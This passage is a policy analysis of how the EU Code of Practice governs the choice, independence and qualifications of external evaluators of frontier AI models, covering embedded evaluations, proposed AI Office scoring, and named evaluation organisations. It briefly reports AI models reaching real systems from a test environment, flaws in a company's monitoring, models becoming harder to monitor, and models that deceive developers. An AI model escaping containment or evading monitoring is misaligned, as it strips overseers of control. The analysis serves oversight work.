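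This method is weak because a company chooses its words carefully, and evaluators may miss a danger that no claim covers. The GovAI paper therefore recommends that embedded evaluators eventually investigate a wider range of areas. At a minimum, they should examine how the company monitors its internal agents, what those agents are allowed to do and whether the models are aligned with the developer's intentions. The evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months.

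OpenAI's first agreements are more modest. On 16 November 2026 it signed up four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months, with "scoped rules of access", to study training, testing and internal use. Four months is more than four times the period in the Code's example.

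NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the programme's access as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but reached a similar conclusion about access. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which is valuable because it lets outsiders judge how far to trust a reassuring result.

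### The January 2027 workshop

The Code does not expressly require embedded evaluations, and one could replace the required model evaluations only if it included suitable tests of the model, not just a review of office procedures. But Measure 3.2 requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations of a model's capabilities, tendencies, effects and "affordances", which include its access to tools and the level of human oversight. An embedded team that checks what a company's agents can do is assessing some of these.

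The AI Office will hold an online workshop in January 2027 on the "state of the art" in embedded evaluations. If the Office came to regard these evaluations as the state of the art for assessing loss of control, a signatory would find it harder to justify offering only remote access. The European Commission has not said that it will regard them this way.

The AI Office asks whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, usage logs, monitoring systems and incident records, and whether they should hear in advance about new training methods. It also asks how long evaluations should last, and how to resolve disputes if an evaluator wants to widen the scope. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* sensibly proposes resolving such disputes by giving evaluators any additional information they request unless the company has a specific reason to refuse, which it would have to share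 with them.

The transparency questions cover publication rights, the grounds for redacting or delaying a report, and whether a report should indicate what is missing. The existing proposals largely agree on these questions. The AI Evaluator Forum would allow redactions only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety. The GovAI paper adds that the evaluator should state whether a redaction affects the conclusions.

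The AI Office also asks which qualifications embedded evaluators need beyond those it discussed at an earlier workshop in July 2026, and how to credit experience covered by confidentiality agreements. An evaluator's most relevant work may be a report that nobody outside one company has read. The AI Office could let evaluators show it such work in confidence, but the original contract would have to allow this.

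### Whether deeper access weakens independence

Close contact with a company can make an evaluator less independent, but so can a lack of access, because a remote evaluator sees only what the company sends. An evaluator working inside the company can compare an official description with what engineers say and what the systems do, and so relies less on the company's word.

The controls that usually come with deep access could each help a company watch or silence a critic. The GovAI paper suggests protecting secrets with measures such as company-managed computers, logs of evaluators' activity and checks on material that leaves the building. It also mentions exit clauses that would let a company withdraw before the evaluator publishes anything.

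For evaluations under Appendix 3.5, some of these controls also conflict with the Code unless the evaluator agrees to them. A company computer that logs everything would store the inputs and outputs of the evaluator's tests, which requires the evaluator's express permission. The contract could let the company record which systems an evaluator opened, but not the content of the tests. An exit clause would be harder to justify, because it would let the company see the results before deciding whether to publish.

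Working alongside a company's staff for months can also affect evaluators' judgement. They may come to like the people they assess, adopt their assumptions or hope for a job. The AI Office therefore asks about cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators. The GovAI paper emphasises cooling-off periods before an evaluator joins a competitor, which protect the host company's secrets. Protecting independence requires a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins the host itself. Under American law, certain senior bank examiners must wait one year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised.

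The drawback of rotation is that newcomers have to learn the company's systems. METR found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring only through detailed knowledge of its systems. A team of six could replace two members every four months, so that nobody stayed longer than a year and four people always knew the systems.

In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the organisations calling for embedded evaluation share board members, funders and ties to the industry. Rules on access do not address this objection. If he is right, hosting several organisations, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommends, would add less independent judgement than it would if they were unconnected. A company could reduce this problem by including at least one team with different funders and a different professional background, even if that team needed more time to learn the company's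 systems.

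## Who decides whether an evaluator qualifies

The company that needs its model tested decides which outside evaluators are independent and adequately qualified, and nobody has to approve its choice in advance. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the company explains its choice to the AI Office in the Model Report, and the AI Office can question it afterwards. In 2026 the AI Office began developing its own system for scoring evaluators.

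### The explanation in the Model Report

Measure 7.4 requires the company to base this explanation on the qualification criteria, or to justify having used no outside evaluator. The Code doesn't specify how detailed the explanation must be. For example, if a company hires a firm to test a model for cyber offence and writes only that the firm is "a recognised leader in AI safety", it has addressed none of the three conditions for adequate qualification. A useful explanation would give facts that the AI Office could check, which it can't do with a reputation. It would describe what the firm's staff know about network attacks, list the model evaluations they have run, explain how the firm isolates its test networks and confirm that it has signed a confidentiality agreement.

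Measure 7.2 imposes the duty to report how the evaluator's input affected the release. It cites "Appendix Measure 3.5", which does not exist and could mean either Appendix 3.5 or Measure 3.5. Appendix 3.5 is the more natural reading because the decision to release a model comes before the monitoring that Measure 3.5 covers.

Measure 7.3 requires the company to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with the results and the evaluators' access. These samples let the AI Office judge evaluators by their work as well as their credentials. For example, if a sample shows that the model refused a task and the evaluator counted the refusal as a lack of skill, the AI Office has a reason to doubt the evaluator's competence.

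Five samples are too few to find most such errors. If an error affects 10% of the runs, there is a 59% chance that none of five random samples will contain it. With thirty samples, the chance falls to 4%. The AI Office can demand "a sufficiently large number" of further samples, but someone there first has to decide that the evaluation needs closer examination.

### What the AI Office and the public see

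The company must give the AI Office the Model Report with only the redactions that national security laws require, while the public is entitled to much less information.

| Information | AI Office | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Why the company chose the evaluator, or had none | In the Model Report | No express duty to publish |
| How the evaluator's input affected the release | In the Model Report | No express duty to publish |
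| The evaluator's access and resources | In the Model Report, or directly from the evaluator | No express duty to publish |
| Results of the evaluations | All relevant results, with samples | A high-level description, if the company must publish a summary |
| The evaluator's own report | If available and confidentiality allows | If the evaluator publishes it and its contract allows |
| Criteria for choosing evaluators after release | Published | Published |

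A company publishes a summary of its Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it may remove sensitive commercial information. The Code expressly requires only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, so a company could publish a compliant summary that names no evaluator. One could argue that the name is still necessary to assess the risks, since readers can't judge how far to trust a reassuring result without knowing who produced it.

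Oddly, the company can keep secret its reasons for choosing the evaluators whose findings influenced the release, even though the criteria for evaluators who want to test a model already on the market are public (last row of the table).

The AI Office sees more, but often too late to influence the choice of evaluator. The company only has to deliver the Model Report "by the time" it places the model on the market, which could be launch day. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days later, but it must send an interim report without delay. The interim report must include the information from Measure 7.2 but can omit that from Measures 7.3 and 7.4. The AI Office could therefore learn at launch that an outside evaluation supported the release, then wait three weeks to learn why the company considered the evaluator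 qualified.

The AI Office can also ask for more than the Model Report contains. Measure 10.1 requires companies to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and to provide this information on request. Rejecting every evaluator who applied is plausibly a key decision. If so, a company could not avoid questions about its failed search for an evaluator by keeping no record of it.

### What companies have disclosed

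In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared companies' disclosures about outside testing with Appendices 3.4 and 3.5, using public documents and the companies' survey answers. The Commission could not yet enforce the duties, so the comparison shows the companies' starting point. The table covers the four compared companies that have signed the safety chapter.

| Company and model | Evaluators named | Longest continuous access before release |
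|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Not stated |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and two government institutes | More than two weeks, up to three |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | More than three weeks, up to five |
| xAI, Grok 4 | None | More than five weeks |

The two companies that reported the longest access did not name their evaluators, so outsiders could not check the figures with them. xAI's figure is also higher than any that Charnock and colleagues found in their review of public documents.

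A long list of evaluators may include some who wouldn't qualify. The nine that OpenAI listed included Microsoft's red team, and Microsoft was one of OpenAI's largest investors and business partners. Microsoft may not have depended on OpenAI in the Code's sense, but a company that relied on such a team for the required evaluation would have to address the conflict of interest.

Google DeepMind said it selected outside organisations for their domain expertise, but nobody could check this without the organisations' names. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company's own experts then reviewed the outputs, rated their severity and wrote the internal reports. That arrangement fits Appendix 3.5 badly, because outside evaluators have to conduct the evaluations and be free from the company's control "in reaching conclusions". An outsider who only supplies outputs for the company to draw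 conclusions from meets neither requirement.

### OpenAI's stated reasons

OpenAI has explained more than most companies about how it works with external testers. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes its partners as organisations with "deep expertise in evaluations for key frontier capability and risk areas". This description roughly matches the Code's expertise condition, but it covers the partners as a group and does not explain why OpenAI chose any one of them.

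OpenAI distinguishes independent evaluations from methodology reviews, in which outsiders assess OpenAI's own tests and results, and from expert probing, in which specialists try out the model and record their judgements in a survey. OpenAI used a methodology review for its open-weight model gpt-oss because few outsiders had the infrastructure to retrain the model as an attacker might.

That was a sensible use of limited resources, but a methodology review alone would not satisfy Appendix 3.5, which requires outsiders to conduct evaluations themselves. Expert probing comes closer, but a biologist who fills in OpenAI's survey may have no experience conducting model evaluations, and OpenAI designs the exercise. Of the three kinds of work, only the independent evaluations clearly fit the Code.

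OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. Payment never depends on the results. But outsiders may still struggle to judge an assessor's independence, because a clause in excerpts from OpenAI's contracts makes "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" confidential. An assessor bound by that clause would need OpenAI's agreement to publish its contract as proof that it was free to reach its own conclusions. OpenAI also reviews and approves publications based on unreleased models.

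OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the safety framework that OpenAI adopted under the Code. It describes "resource-intensive third party evaluations" as additional evidence for deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, which is also their role in the Code.

OpenAI's approach to harmful manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code. Its framework suggests that monitoring after release may address this risk better than evaluating the model beforehand. OpenAI may be right, since influence campaigns depend heavily on how people use a model. But if Appendix 3.5 requires outside testing for each risk, OpenAI needs either an outside evaluator for manipulation or an exemption, and neither exemption covers a company's belief that testing is unsuitable. Read literally, though, Measure 7.4 would not require OpenAI to justify the lack of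 outside testing for manipulation if it used an outside evaluator for another risk.

OpenAI described its compliance work in *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published two days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. The statement mentions a network of outside experts and collaborations with the American and British government institutes. It names no private evaluator and does not explain why any evaluator was suitable. OpenAI's explanations to the AI Office may be much better, since the Code requires explanations to the Office but not to the public.

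### The AI Office's scoring proposal

On 12 June 2026 the European Commission invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of outside evaluators. It selected participants for their experience in evaluating general-purpose models, the quality of their published work on AI governance, or both. It chose 20 organisations, and experts from 19 of them attended the online workshop on 15 July.

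The AI Office presented its proposed requirements at the workshop. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* gives the aim as developing and communicating "(parts of) a system for scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence ...". Participants gave positive feedback but also raised questions and concerns. They suggested clarifications to the scoring system and discussed how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a report it published on 21 October.

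According to the Commission's summary, evaluators should have domain expertise and the skills to evaluate systemic risks, and be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". This is stricter than the Code's wording, which refers to "dependence", because a client that provides only 5% of an evaluator's income might influence it slightly without making it dependent. A website summary can't change the Code's definition, and the AI Office may have meant the same thing by both words. But if the AI Office scored evaluators on influence, some that meet the Code's definition could receive low scores.

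A score also differs from the Code's tests, which an evaluator either passes or fails. Suppose the AI Office rates evaluators from 1 to 5 in four areas (an invented scheme):

| Area | Evaluator X | Evaluator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | 5 | 3 |
| Testing skill | 5 | 3 |
| Financial independence | 1 | 4 |
| Management independence | 5 | 4 |
| Average | 4.0 | 3.5 |

Evaluator X has the better average, but if its score of 1 means that it could not survive without the company's money, the Code disqualifies it. The AI Office would need a minimum score in every area, and could use the average only to compare evaluators that met every minimum.

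Independence is also difficult to score because it depends on whose model the evaluator is testing. An evaluator that earns 60% of its income from one company may be dependent on that company but fully independent of the company's competitors. A single public score for independence would therefore be wrong for at least one company. Expertise is easier to score for all companies at once, provided that each risk has its own score.

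The experts who advised on the scores may have a conflict of interest. The AI Office looked for organisations that evaluate models, so it probably consulted some of those it would later score. These evaluators know well which requirements are realistic, but the established ones could benefit from criteria that reward a long record. Comments from companies, newer evaluators and people with no stake in the market would help the AI Office notice such a bias.

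### The standing of the report

The October report expresses the AI Office's "current views", which may change as the field develops. It does not amend the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the safety chapter in accordance with "any AI Office guidance on the AI Act", but it is doubtful that a workshop report of current views counts as such guidance.

A company would still be unwise to ignore the report, because the office that wrote it also reviews Model Reports and prepares enforcement. A company that hires an evaluator with an obvious weakness under the proposed criteria should expect questions about it.

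The AI Office has not settled who should grade evaluators. In its November call for a workshop on embedded evaluation, the European Commission asked what role public tiers of qualification could play for embedded evaluators and who could grade them, giving "a regulator such as the AI Office" as an example.

Membership of the AI Office's existing Network of Evaluators doesn't replace a grade, and a company can't cite it as proof that an evaluator is qualified. Participants in either of two workshops, held in December 2024 and April 2025, became members by consenting. The European Commission describes the network as a group of research institutions, companies and public bodies that works on better evaluation methods. It grew out of the first workshop, which more than 70 organisations attended.

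### Experts whom the Commission appoints

The AI Office excluded two groups from the July workshop because the AI Act has its own rules for them. The first is the scientific panel under Article 68, which advises the AI Office and can alert it to systemic risks. The second is the independent experts, including panel members, whom the Commission can appoint under Article 92 to evaluate a model on its behalf.

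These experts answer to the Commission, and the company has no say in choosing them. The European Commission (2025) invited individuals to join the panel in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. Members may not delegate their work, and they can lose their place if they no longer meet the independence requirements. Suitable candidates who are not appointed go on a reserve list. The panel held its second regular meeting, the first in person, on 23 November 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

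The independence test is also broader, because Article 68 requires independence from "any provider" of AI systems or general-purpose models, while the Code requires independence from the company that signs it. An employee of an evaluation firm that gets its income from ten AI companies might therefore be unsuitable for the panel, even if the firm depends on no single company and qualifies under the Code. Conversely, a professor could join the panel without the experience conducting model evaluations that Appendix 3.5 requires.

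An evaluation by the Commission's own experts could show that the company chose a poor evaluator. If the experts found a dangerous ability that the company's evaluator had missed with similar access, the AI Office would have much better evidence about that evaluator than any list of qualifications. The experts would need enough access for the comparison to be fair. In comments on the Commission's March 2026 draft procedural rules, the Future of Life Institute (2026) linked access to both the rigour of evaluations and others' confidence in their findings.

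### The requests for information

The AI Office can also question companies directly. Its first formal requests, in August 2026, were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, found them more complicated than the title suggests. The AI Office could use its questions on Article 55 to get facts that the Model Report may omit, such as the evaluator's fees.

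Mätzler also reports that the AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and evaluation, and has launched a tool for whistleblowers. The tool could matter for evaluators' independence because employees could use it to report that a company had pressed an evaluator to soften its findings. Model Reports are unlikely to include this information.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about their recent safety incidents. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, relays a report that the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and how the companies changed their risk assessment and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The answers could show whether the companies still consider their previous evaluators and test environments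 adequate.

Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders in which three civil society organisations, supported by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued that the law's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. The organisations called for the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including evaluation results. The choice of evaluator is an example, because a company declares that its evaluator is qualified and the AI Office then relies on that evaluator to check the company's other declarations.

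### Leaving the choice to companies

There are good reasons to let companies choose their evaluators. Companies know their models best, which helps them see which skills a test requires. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, emphasises that internal teams have deep knowledge of their systems and development processes. Letting companies choose also leaves responsibility with them, where Article 55 places it. If the AI Office assigned an evaluator that then missed a danger, the company could blame the AI Office.

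The main disadvantage is that a company can choose the most lenient qualified evaluator. Suppose three qualified firms would estimate a model's success rate on a set of attacks at 30%, 38% and 45%, and the company's limit is 40%. If the company knows their habits, it can choose the first firm and truthfully report that a qualified evaluator found the risk acceptable. An explanation based on qualifications would not reveal this, because all three firms are qualified. The AI Office could notice a pattern if it compared the same evaluators' work across several companies.

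Companies also help shape the standards by which others judge evaluations. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design valid tests of advanced models, and OpenAI hopes it will inform emerging standards. Such advice is valuable because OpenAI has seen many evaluations go wrong, but advice from companies alone would be a poor basis for deciding who is qualified.

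### Scores from the regulator

If the AI Office scored evaluators, companies would know in advance which ones it considers adequate. The exemption for companies that search for a qualified evaluator and fail to find one would also be harder to abuse. For example, if the AI Office had rated six evaluators as adequate for biological risk, a company that claimed to have found none would have to explain why it could not appoint any of the six.

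Scoring evaluators might even save the AI Office work. Suppose ten companies each have one leading model and assess it for four risks twice in a year. If they need an outside evaluation for every risk each time, the AI Office will receive 80 explanations of how they chose their evaluators. Scoring 20 evaluators for two risks each would take 40 assessments, and every company could use the results. The AI Office would still have to check independence separately for each contract.

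The AI Office would need experts to score evaluators well. The chairs who drafted the *Safety & Security Chapter* called for 100 people in the office's safety unit, far more than the 36 who now work in the unit with the enforcement powers. With too few staff, scores would soon be out of date, and an evaluator could keep a high score for biological risk for months after losing its only virologist.

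Public scores could also make it hard for lower-rated evaluators to catch up. Companies would have little reason to choose an evaluator rated 3 over one rated 5, so the lower-rated one could struggle to gain the experience it needed to improve. Publishing only whether an evaluator had reached the minimum would reduce this problem but would give companies less help in choosing.

### Standards set by evaluators

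Evaluators could instead judge themselves against a common standard. The AI Evaluator Forum has written one, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. In a separate letter on embedded evaluation, the Forum adds that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 leaves serious gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In his reading, evaluators must disclose ownership by a competitor of the company they evaluate, but AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling them, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He also thinks AEF-1 cannot stop the prospect of future access from influencing an evaluation.

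The Code shares several of these gaps, but it requires a "suitable" conflict-of-interest policy, and a company could not safely treat compliance with AEF-1 as proof that an evaluator has one. His criticism also shows the limits of self-regulation. Even evaluators who write the rules in good faith have an interest in rules that their own staff and funders can satisfy.

### Formal accreditation

Accreditation would go further than a score. An official body would check an evaluator against a fixed standard, repeat the check periodically and withdraw approval if the evaluator no longer passed. The AI Act already relies on officially approved private bodies, called notified bodies, to check some high-risk AI systems, but it has no equivalent for evaluators of general-purpose models.

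The think tank interface has proposed that the AI Office create an accreditation scheme for its network of evaluators, with active oversight of their competence, independence and integrity. It argues that companies would then be more confident about sharing sensitive information. This is plausible, since a company currently has to judge for itself whether an unfamiliar evaluator can keep that information confidential.

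Accreditation requires a standard that examiners can apply consistently, and a standard for the skills needed to test a model for deception or loss of control would quickly go out of date. A demanding standard would also worsen the shortage of evaluators, but relaxing it would give weak evaluators an official endorsement. Unless the Code or the law changed, companies could still use an unaccredited evaluator that met the three conditions.

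The AI Office could accredit evaluators for information security first, because auditors already certify organisations against standards such as ISO 27001. It could score expertise separately for each risk and revise the criteria as test methods change. It would do better to check independence for each contract, since an evaluator that is independent of a company this year may depend on it by the time the next model is ready.

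## Whether existing evaluation nonprofits meet the criteria

The EU has no accreditation scheme for evaluators of general-purpose models, so judging whether an organisation qualifies means comparing its public statements with the Code's wording. On that comparison, METR comes closest to meeting every criterion, at least for loss of control. Apollo Research has similar expertise, but it charges the companies it evaluates, and its financial independence is harder to judge. Neither organisation can cover all four specified risks.

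### Legal form and overall reading

METR is a nonprofit, as is Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for studying how AI models behave. Transluce's *Governance* page lists it as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. Apollo Research stopped being a nonprofit in January 2026, when it left the charity that had housed it and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

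The Code accepts any "natural or legal person", so Apollo Research did not lose its eligibility by changing its legal form. A nonprofit has no shareholders who would gain from pleasing a client, but it can depend on one company as much as a business can.

The table applies the Code's tests to these three organisations and to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that OpenAI listed among the testers of GPT-5. The ratings are the author's readings, not rulings by the AI Office. "Not shown" means the public material consulted does not settle whether the organisation meets the test, though it may well do so.

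| Criterion | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce | SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial independence | Met: takes no money from AI companies | Arguable: charges the companies it evaluates; share per client undisclosed | Not shown: charity status does not reveal who pays | Not shown: selection by OpenAI reveals nothing about income |
| Operational independence | Arguable: uses large amounts of free model access | Arguable: has worked with many developers, but now has a team inside OpenAI | Not shown: no evidence on who supplies its computing power | Not shown: no evidence on who supplies its computing power |
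| Management independence | Met: no owners, and no declared company role in running it | Met: refuses investment from companies it evaluates | Arguable: no owners, but directors can have ties | Not shown: no evidence on its board |
| Expertise in loss of control | Met: long record of testing autonomous agents | Met: specialises in models that deceive their developers | Arguable: studies agents' behaviour and investigates incidents | Not shown: different specialism |
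| Expertise in cyber offence | Arguable: strong on agents and software, less clearly on attacks | Not shown: different specialism | Not shown: no specific record | Not shown: different specialism |
| Expertise in CBRN | Arguable: through a partnership with RAND | Not shown: different specialism | Not shown: no specific record | Arguable for biology: relevant specialism, but selection is not proof |
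| Expertise in harmful manipulation | Not shown: no specific record | Not shown: no specific record | Not shown: no specific record | Not shown: different specialism |
| Information security | Met for remote testing: outside certification and yearly audits | Arguable: certification still in progress in November 2025 | Not shown: no evidence on its protocols | Not shown: OpenAI's trust is only indirect evidence |
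| Confidentiality | Met: detailed policy and a record of handling secrets | Met: restrictive publication rules and a record of confidential work | Not shown: depends on its contracts | Arguable: work on a new model normally requires an agreement |

The independence ratings assume a typical large provider, because the Code's criterion concerns dependence on a particular signatory. The confidentiality ratings are provisional because the Code requires an evaluator to have agreed to protect the information in question, and even a good general policy cannot replace that agreement.

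### METR's donors and free tokens

METR's listed donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), foundations such as Pew, Packard and Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. It has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations that employees of frontier AI companies make or direct. METR passes the most useful test of financial dependence, because it could still pay its staff if any one provider broke off relations.

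METR's rule on donations from AI company employees used to be looser. Its founder, posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as elizabethbarnes, wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of its funding. Many such employees own shares in their employer, so people who could gain financially from a mild report could have supplied almost half of METR's funding. The Code's wording might not have excluded METR, because an employee who donates personal savings is not the signatory. METR's present ban on these donations removes that problem.

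METR's donor list does not show how much each donor gave or which donors own shares in AI companies. A donor's shareholding would not make METR dependent on a provider in the Code's sense, but METR's conflict-of-interest policy would have to address it. METR publishes this policy and commits to disclosing any unresolved conflict in the relevant report. This is more useful to readers than a general promise of integrity because they learn about the conflict alongside the finding it might affect.

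METR's case for meeting the criteria is weakest on operational independence. AI companies bill for their models by the token (a word or part of a word), and METR receives "significant free tokens", which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Free tokens for required evaluations do not prevent METR from meeting the independence criterion, but a company could withdraw the tokens METR uses for its other research and everyday engineering.

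How much this matters depends on the value of the tokens each company provides, which METR's account of its funding does not include. Suppose the tokens would cost €3 million a year at full price. If five companies contributed equally, a quarrel with one could lose METR €600,000 worth of tokens a year, which an organisation with its donors could probably replace. If one company supplied four-fifths, the loss would be €2.4 million and METR might have to abandon projects. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, all of which have provided access and tokens, so it seems unlikely to depend heavily on one of them. METR could settle the question by publishing the approximate value of each company's tokens.

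METR's staff list omits former employers, so it doesn't show how many staff have worked for a provider. Staff leaving to join providers is also a risk, because an evaluator's employees know that a company they are testing could hire them for much more money. In a forum post, METR's founder described the "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies as a constraint on recruitment.

### METR's other roles

METR also advises the people who write and apply the rules. It has a technical assistance contract with the AI Office on methods for assessing loss of control. The contract provides a small part of METR's income and does not affect its independence from providers. But the AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators, so it would be scoring its own contractor, possibly on methods METR had recommended. The AI Office could reduce this conflict by keeping the staff who manage the contract out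 of the scoring.

METR has also helped shape company policies by prototyping an approach in which developers plan stronger safeguards as their models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies built on that idea. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* offers companies sample wording for the framework the Code requires, including passages on qualified evaluation teams and independent external evaluators. METR placed the draft in the public domain but warns that it may not fully comply with the Code and does not represent METR's recommendations.

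Free templates create no financial dependence, but they could lead to self-review, in which an evaluator judges a company's use of a method the evaluator designed. If METR found that a company had followed the template and was still unsafe, it would be criticising its own work. The problem is small for ordinary tests of a model's capabilities, because the results do not depend on the template. It would be larger for a review of the company's whole risk management system, but Appendix 3.5 does not require such a review.

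### METR's expertise

METR has mainly measured what AI agents can do on a computer, from small code edits to fully autonomous research. More recently it has studied whether agents might take unintended actions, and whether anyone could detect and contain them. Both subjects are central to loss of control, and the work involves designing and running tests, so METR meets both parts of the expertise condition for that risk.

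In October 2025, METR reviewed OpenAI's methods for testing gpt-oss and Anthropic's Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report. These reviews demonstrate knowledge of the risk, but a company justifying its choice of METR under Appendix 3.5 should cite the tests that METR conducted itself.

For biological risk, METR works with RAND, an American policy research organisation. RAND's *Canary*, a joint initiative with METR on evaluating models before release, combines RAND's experience in policy research with METR's skill in evaluating autonomous behaviour, and includes biosecurity research. A company would have to appoint one of the two organisations and let it draw on the other's staff, and those with biological knowledge would have to take a real part in designing and grading the tests.

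### How METR protects information

METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within METR. Information about unreleased models is among the most restricted. Only researchers working on an evaluation can generate or see the model's outputs, and they refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even in conversations where everyone knows which company made it. For each evaluation, METR makes a secret copy of its testing code that only the evaluation team can open.

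New METR staff practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR warns them about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry shown on a meeting-room display, or a denial that METR has access to one model, which could reveal something about the others. It also warns them against betting on public prediction markets where they may have inside knowledge. It checks backgrounds and references when hiring, and keeps a log of slips and near misses.

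METR's technical measures include strong authentication, a restricted list of approved devices and software, and central monitoring of logs. METR has a SOC 2 Type I certification. SOC 2 is an auditing standard for how organisations protect data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls at one point in time, but not how well they work over a period, which requires a Type II report. METR also runs its own security tests and audits at least once a year.

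These measures appear sufficient for an evaluator that tests a model through a remote interface, but may not be for one that holds a copy of an unreleased model's parameters. METR's February 2026 description also focuses on leaks and intruders and does not cover how METR contains a model that attempts a cyberattack. In a July review, Anthropic found that its models had reached real systems from a test environment. A company would therefore need evidence of containment before treating METR's security as appropriate for cyber offence evaluations.

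METR's confidentiality rules also limit criticism somewhat. Staff must base comments about AI companies on public information and avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company is close to having a certain capability, except in official communications. This makes it safer for companies to share secrets, but the public will learn what METR found only if METR chooses to publish a formal report and its contract allows it. The same policy assigns confidentiality levels to information about METR's funding and its relationships with companies, so the AI Office might have to request this information in confidence to assess METR's independence fully.

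### METR's account of its own restraint

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how METR's relationships with companies affected its work, which evaluators rarely do. METR offered companies a "silent exit option", which apparently let them withdraw without a public announcement. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies.

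METR stands by its claims and conclusions. Leaving out a weak and marginal claim is ordinary editing. The other choices are worse for readers. A company that could leave silently had less reason to tolerate an unwelcome result, and readers got little help in working out which company was managing its risks worst.

METR would still satisfy the Code's definition, because none of this shows that a provider controlled its conclusions. But it does show that an evaluator with no financial dependence on AI companies can make concessions to keep their cooperation. Brundage and colleagues, three of whom work for METR, had described that pressure as possible but hadn't documented a case. METR's openness counts in its favour, because few readers could have discovered the concessions for themselves. METR also wants clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and the public, which would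 spare evaluators from bargaining over each redaction.

### The redacted evidence from Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which relied on Anthropic's internal data. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

The case supports METR's qualification on security and independence. Anthropic trusted METR with some of its most sensitive information, which suggests that a demanding provider considered METR's security appropriate. METR also published its finding that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated how much the company's research was speeding up. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would be unlikely to publish that.

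The redactions are harder to assess because Anthropic's reason for them is plausible, but they prevent readers from checking whether the evidence supports METR's estimate. Details of what makes AI research faster could help a competitor and make the whole field less safe. However, the more a company removes, the more readers have to rely on the evaluator's competence and independence, so gaps in METR's disclosures about tokens or donors matter more for this report than for one with public data.

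Under the Code, a company that redacts evidence does not necessarily control the evaluator's conclusions. It would control them if the contract let it remove a conclusion, or enough of the reasoning to make the published conclusion misleading. METR disclosed that the most informative evidence was missing, which is a partial safeguard because readers then know that the public version is not the full case.

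METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, whereas Appendix 3.5 requires an evaluation of a particular model before release. In a required evaluation, fear of helping a competitor would justify a shorter public report but not withholding the results from the AI Office.

### The dispute over contacts with METR

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding, after an investigation, that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

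The three researchers dispute this account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

The public accounts do not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to control how its secrets are disclosed, even to a trusted evaluator. Staff who work with an evaluator also need to speak frankly, and a rule that the company enforces only after an awkward conversation would discourage that.

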